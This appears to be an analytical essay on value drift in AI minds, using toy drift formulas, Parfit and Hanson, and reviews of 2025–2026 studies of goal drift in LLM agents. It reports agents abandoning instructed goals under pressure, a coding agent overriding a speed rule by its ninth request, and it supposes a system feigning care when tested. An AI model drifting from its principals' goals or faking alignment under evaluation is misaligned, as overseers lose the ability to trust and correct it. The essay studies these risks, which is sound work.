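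*Value drift* is change over time in what a mind aims at, not in its beliefs or skills. The claim about fast minds is that drift depends on subjective time, because people change as they live and think, so a mind that thinks more should change more. The claim about undying minds is that drift is a kind of decay, which happens in clock time and which careful copying can prevent. Each claim may be right about some minds, but both may be wrong about a language model, whose values probably change most when its developers retrain it.

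### Five clocks for drift

Values can change for several reasons, and each reason has its own clock.

| Clock | What changes the mind's values | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Clock time | Its surroundings change, bringing new owners, laws and technology | Keeping its surroundings the same |
| Subjective time | It has new experiences and reflects on them | Restoring an earlier copy |
| Retrainings or versions | Training alters its weights | Leaving the weights alone |
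| Copies or successors | Copies develop differently, and successors inherit goals imperfectly | Comparing them with the original |
| Length of a working session | Recent events outweigh its original instructions | Starting a new session |

Making an exact copy of a mind doesn't change anyone's values, but it adds another mind whose values might change. Suppose that each of 1,000 copies has an independent 1% chance per year of acquiring a very different goal. About ten will in a typical year, and the chance that none will is about one in 23,000. This matters much more if one rogue copy can do serious harm than if the copies decide everything by majority vote.

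### An illustration over ten years

Three of these clocks are enough to show how much the choice matters. Let a be the drift per clock year, b the drift per subjective year and c the drift per retraining. After t clock years and n retrainings,

drift = a × t + b × s × t + c × n

The table uses invented rates of a = 0.01, b = 0.001 and c = 0.05, and covers ten clock years. The units are arbitrary, so only the comparisons mean anything.

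| Mind | From clock time | From subjective time | From retraining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human speed, no retraining | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.11 |
| s = 1,000, no retraining | 0.1 | 10 | 0 | 10.1 |
| Human speed, two retrainings a year | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 | 1.11 |
| s = 1,000, goals checked against stored copies | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

The fast mind drifts more than any other in the table if experience can change its goals, and less than any other if it can't. A mind without checks or retraining has to run at more than about 101 times human speed to drift further than the mind its developers retrain twice a year.

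The last row assumes that the checks are frequent by the mind's own clock. A mind at s = 1,000 whose owners check it once a clock year has a thousand subjective years between checks, in which it can drift by 1. With daily checks, it can drift by about 0.003 between checks.

The formula also assumes that every change pushes in the same direction. If the fast mind's values move in a random direction each subjective year, most of the changes cancel out. After 10,000 subjective years, its values have typically moved only 100 times as far as in one year, because the typical distance grows with the square root of the number of steps. The subjective term is then 0.1 instead of 10. If the twenty retrainings all push the other mind the same way, perhaps because its developers want it to become more obedient, that mind ends up much further from where it began.

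"A thousand years' worth" of drift is a vague amount. The phrase may bring to mind how far European values have moved since the eleventh century, but that change took about forty generations of new people, along with new religions, machines and governments. We have no comparable evidence of how far a single person's values would drift over a thousand years of thinking.

### Minds that set hard

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson's emulations retire after a few subjective centuries because brains, like other complex adaptive systems, grow inflexible as experience fits them to particular environments. On The Jim Rutt Show, he says they become inflexible after only about one subjective century.

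This is a claim about how well old minds work, and Hanson doesn't say their values stop changing. But if values become less flexible along with habits, the drift per subjective year falls as a mind ages. If it starts at 0.001 and halves every subjective century, the total drift from experience never exceeds about 0.14, however long the mind lives. The fast mind in the table would then score about 0.24 after ten clock years, not 10.1.

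Some change with age is directional. *The Age of Em* predicts that most emulations will have a subjective age of 50 or more, and that they will prefer peace to excitement, form stronger attachments, and be more trusting and less inclined to lie. A young emulation at s = 1,000 could therefore become noticeably milder within a clock month and change little after that.

A society of inflexible minds can still change its values by replacing its members. If a firm trains one young emulation, archives it, and copies each new batch of workers from the archive, every batch starts with the same values. If it instead copies each batch from the most productive worker in the previous one, small differences in values can accumulate. With one batch per subjective century and s = 1,000, the firm completes ten rounds of selection per clock year.

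### Connections over a long life

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) gives a reason to think that a long enough life will leave little of the original person. It distinguishes two relations between an earlier and a later self. They are *connected* if the later self directly remembers what the earlier one did, carries out its intentions, or still has its beliefs and desires. They are *continuous* if a chain of selves links them, each strongly connected to the next. Connections weaken over the years, but continuity can last even when few of them remain.

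Suppose a mind loses 2% of its remaining direct connections every subjective year, a rate invented for illustration. It keeps half of them after 34 subjective years, 13% after a century and about two in a billion after a thousand years. At s = 1,000, those thousand years take one clock year. The mind is then still fully continuous with the one its owners started, because it never changed much from one subjective day to the next, but the two minds have almost nothing in common.

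This supports the claim about fast minds only if values fade as memories do. Most people have forgotten nearly every day of their childhood but still hold many of the values they learned then. A mind might lose all its memories of its first century and still be honest. Parfit's distinction is therefore a good reason to consider subjective time, but we still need evidence about how fast values change.

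Parfit also described a young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates in several years. He means to give the land to the peasants but fears that his ideals will fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke, and he makes her promise not to revoke it even if he asks. An AI that expects its goals to change has a reason to act early, but it might instead try to bind its later self, as the nobleman did. A digital mind could also store an exact copy of its present self to compare with its later self.

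### Can error correction keep goals fixed?

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* that advanced AI would let an institution keep its values for a very long time. The institution could store a wide range of complex values digitally, use error correction to preserve the record exactly, and keep copies in many places in case of local disasters. They conclude that it could become so stable that only a worldwide catastrophe or intelligent action would interrupt it.

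Error correction can make lasting changes to an institution's stored values very rare. Suppose a description of those values takes up a trillion bits, and each bit has a one-in-a-billion chance of flipping in a given year. A single copy picks up about 1,000 errors a year. If the institution instead keeps three copies, compares them every year and corrects each bit to the majority value, an error survives only if the same bit flips in two copies in the same year. The chance of that is about 3 in 10¹⁸ per bit, so the institution can expect one lasting error every 330,000 years. With five copies, it can expect one every hundred trillion years. As with backups of a mind, lasting errors would be far more common if the copies shared a cause of failure, such as a bad repair program that runs on all five.

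Preserving a file keeps an AI's goals intact only if the file contains them. Nobody knows how to separate a language model's goals from the rest of its thinking. If they were separate, the model could learn freely while its owners protected the part that held the goals. But the weights that encode its knowledge of grammar and chemistry also encode whatever goals it has. Its owners can keep those goals fixed by freezing all the weights, but then the model can't learn by changing them.

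A mind's owners could let one copy learn and consult a frozen copy before important decisions. But a frozen copy from 2026 judging a proposal in 2526 would need someone to explain five centuries of history to it, and whoever chose the explanation could influence the verdict. If the owners ran the frozen copy long enough for it to understand the proposal fully, it might change too.

Error correction also fixes only copying errors. Suppose a system has orders to keep a river fit for salmon, and engineers turn the river into a chain of reservoirs. The orders may be intact and still not determine what the system should do. It has to interpret them, and a series of reasonable interpretations may lead far from what the people who gave them wanted. The fast mind with checked goals still scores 0.1 in the illustration because of changes like this, which come from its surroundings.

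Some changes in values are improvements. An institution that wanted to rule out drift completely might have to block any reasoning that could lead to it, including much of philosophy. That could also slow its technological progress, because people often have to settle philosophical questions before they can use a new technology safely. Rivals that allowed such reasoning might then overtake it and end its stability through "intelligent action".

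The argument is strong as a claim that determined people or AIs could preserve a mind's values. It doesn't show that an undying mind will keep its values by default, because someone has to decide which values to store, keep paying for the checks, and restore the old values whenever a later version of the mind prefers its own.

### Experiments within a session

Researchers have begun to measure drift in language models that work as agents, using software tools to carry out a task over many steps. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. They instructed each model either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The model then received news stories and client emails that pressed it towards the other goal but never included an order to change.

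The main score is the share of its budget that a model puts into suitable stocks without pressure, minus the share it puts into them under pressure. A fall from 80% to 60% scores 0.2, and the maximum is 1. Over thirty steps, models with profit as their goal scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and models with emissions as their goal scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Scores in both groups fell sharply when the instructions stressed that this was the model's only goal.

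In a harder version, the models had to pursue profits for a while and then go back to cutting emissions. They drifted more the longer they had pursued profits. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 steps, though in the hardest runs it was slow to sell those it already held.

When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token, most of the drift disappeared. When they replaced the model's earlier replies with meaningless text, drift grew with the number of such replies. The models seem to have been imitating their own past behaviour, though most of the correlations were not statistically significant. If that explanation is right, even the number of tokens is the wrong unit for measuring drift, because a long, dull document may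 change a model's behaviour less than a dozen bad trades.

Newer models do better on the original test. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found almost no drift over thirty steps in any model except GPT-4o mini. They also found that some apparent drift came from unclear instructions. GPT-5 mini followed the goal imperfectly until the instructions explicitly required it to use its whole budget, including the stocks it already held.

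An agent may also depart from its instructions because its deeper values have stayed the same. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave programming agents twelve requests in a row and a rule to follow throughout. In one test, the rule was to save time by skipping a security check, while comments in the code favoured security. GPT-5 mini obeyed the rule at first, but by the ninth request it was breaking it in every run. It drifted much less when the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed. The researchers counted the rule-breaking as goal drift, but the agent may have valued security from the start and needed several reminders before it overrode the rule. Grok Code Fast 1 moved away from protecting privacy under similar pressure, so training doesn't always produce a preference for the safer option.

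Some failures do not build up gradually. *Vending-Bench*, a test described in *The Horizon Gap* (2026), has models run a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models make a profit in most runs, but every model has some runs that end in a "meltdown" from which it rarely recovers. These breakdowns show no clear link with how full the model's context (the text it can take into account at once) is. They resemble a hazard that may strike early or late more than a gradual decline.

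### Forgetting and short horizons

An agent can break a rule because the rule is no longer in its context. When an agent's history gets too long, the software around it usually replaces the older part with a summary. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave seven models rules such as never emailing anyone outside the company, and later asked them to do something the rules forbade. The models never broke a rule when they had the full history, but they did so 30% of the time after one round of summarising. When the summary kept the rule, there were no violations in the cases that an independent model judged, compared with 38% when the summary left the rule out.

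Putting the rule back restored the agents' obedience, so their goals had not changed. The violation rate rose by 50 percentage points for rules specific to one company, but by only 6 for rules against things that models often refuse to do anyway, such as disclosing secrets. Summarising removed rules from the text but did not alter the models' trained dispositions. This failure is best measured per summary, and it could affect a mind of any speed.

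*Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) uses the term "state drift" for cases in which an agent has the current facts in front of it but acts on an outdated version. An agent that sends a parcel to a customer's old address, when the new one is in the same conversation, has made a mistake about the facts, but its goals may not have changed.

A change in planning horizon can also look like a change in goals. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models play games that included a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and more than 54% of the time until the ninth, but never in the tenth. A simpler explanation than a loss of concern for the other player is that the model was playing for points all along, and in the last round the other player could no longer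 punish it. If so, the drop would come in the twentieth round of a twenty-round game.

These explanations call for different tests. Suppose a system in charge of a river stops planting the riverbank trees that would have kept the water clean in 2080. If it has forgotten an instruction, a reminder will start it planting again. If its horizon has shortened, it will still work to clean the river this month. If it no longer wants a clean river, neither a reminder nor the prospect of a quick result will move it to act, though it may pretend to care if it knows its owners are testing it.

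### From sessions to years

In Arike and colleagues' simulation, each step stands for a quarter of a year, so 64 steps make sixteen years of trading. The models handled about 90,000 tokens in that time, which a person could read in four or five hours. At the same rough rate, the 20 million tokens of Vending-Bench would take about six months of full-time reading. Even the longest of these tests therefore covers far less than one subjective year, and it can't show what a thousand would do.

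Running the tests for longer would not fully solve this problem. When a session ends, its text normally no longer affects the model, and the next session starts from the same weights. A model that drifts by 0.9 in one session may start the next at zero, so multiplying a rate per session by the number of sessions in ten years gives a meaningless total. Arike and colleagues also tested only goals given in the model's instructions, and goals acquired in training may be much more or much less stable.

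Long-term memory can carry changes from one session to the next without retraining. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models stored notes about a user's preferences, such as impatience or a taste for risk, then set them tasks where those preferences were irrelevant. The notes worsened the models' choices at rates of 0.38 to 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 for neutral notes. Remembered experience can therefore affect later behaviour where it shouldn't, but these results don't show how the effect grows over years of use or whether the models' own aims changed.

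A model can also pick up drift from another model's records. Menon and colleagues had newer models take over the investment fund after GPT-4o mini had drifted for thirty steps. Several models that had kept to the goal on their own continued the older model's mistakes, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the original goal. Most models recovered much better in a second setting, a hospital queue, so the risk depends on the task. A company that replaces an agent halfway through a job could reduce the risk by passing on the instructions and the current state of the work, but not the full transcript.

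The largest measured changes come from replacing the model. Among OpenAI's "mini" models, Affonso found that cooperation fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o mini to 38.5% in GPT-4.1 mini and 6.3% in GPT-5 mini. Model size accounts for some of the difference, since the smaller GPT-5 nano cooperated only 1.5% of the time and the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. In Google's Flash models, cooperation rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. Whether this counts as one AI changing or several different AIs, a customer who upgrades gets a model that negotiates differently. The older models' thinking did not produce the new behaviour, so their subjective time does not explain the change.

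*The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (2026) reports a more consistent trend in models from four companies, compared on traits such as excessive deference to authority. The newer major version scored lower in 26 of 30 comparisons, but the trend did not appear between minor releases. This is modest evidence that value drift should be measured per major retraining, since there were only four pairs of models and some pairs also differed in size. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) finds that the values expressed by GPT, Qwen and Llama models have become more tightly clustered with each generation. If that continues, later retrainings may change values less than earlier ones did, though early models such as GPT-2 may have seemed scattered mainly because they often wrote incoherently.

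Retrainings also differ greatly in how much they change. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the opinions of four models on subjects such as immigration during training. Most of the change came in supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate sample answers, and often very early in that stage. One model's share of neutral answers about immigration rose by 38 percentage points and neared its peak within the first 9% of the training steps. With different sample answers, the same model's neutral share rose by only one point. Later training on people's preferences between pairs of answers changed little, because the preferred and rejected answers mostly expressed similar values.

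The invented figure of 0.05 per retraining is therefore an average, and the effect of any single retraining could be very different. A developer might retrain a model twenty times on similar data and barely change its values, then change them more with one new set of sample answers than all twenty retrainings did.
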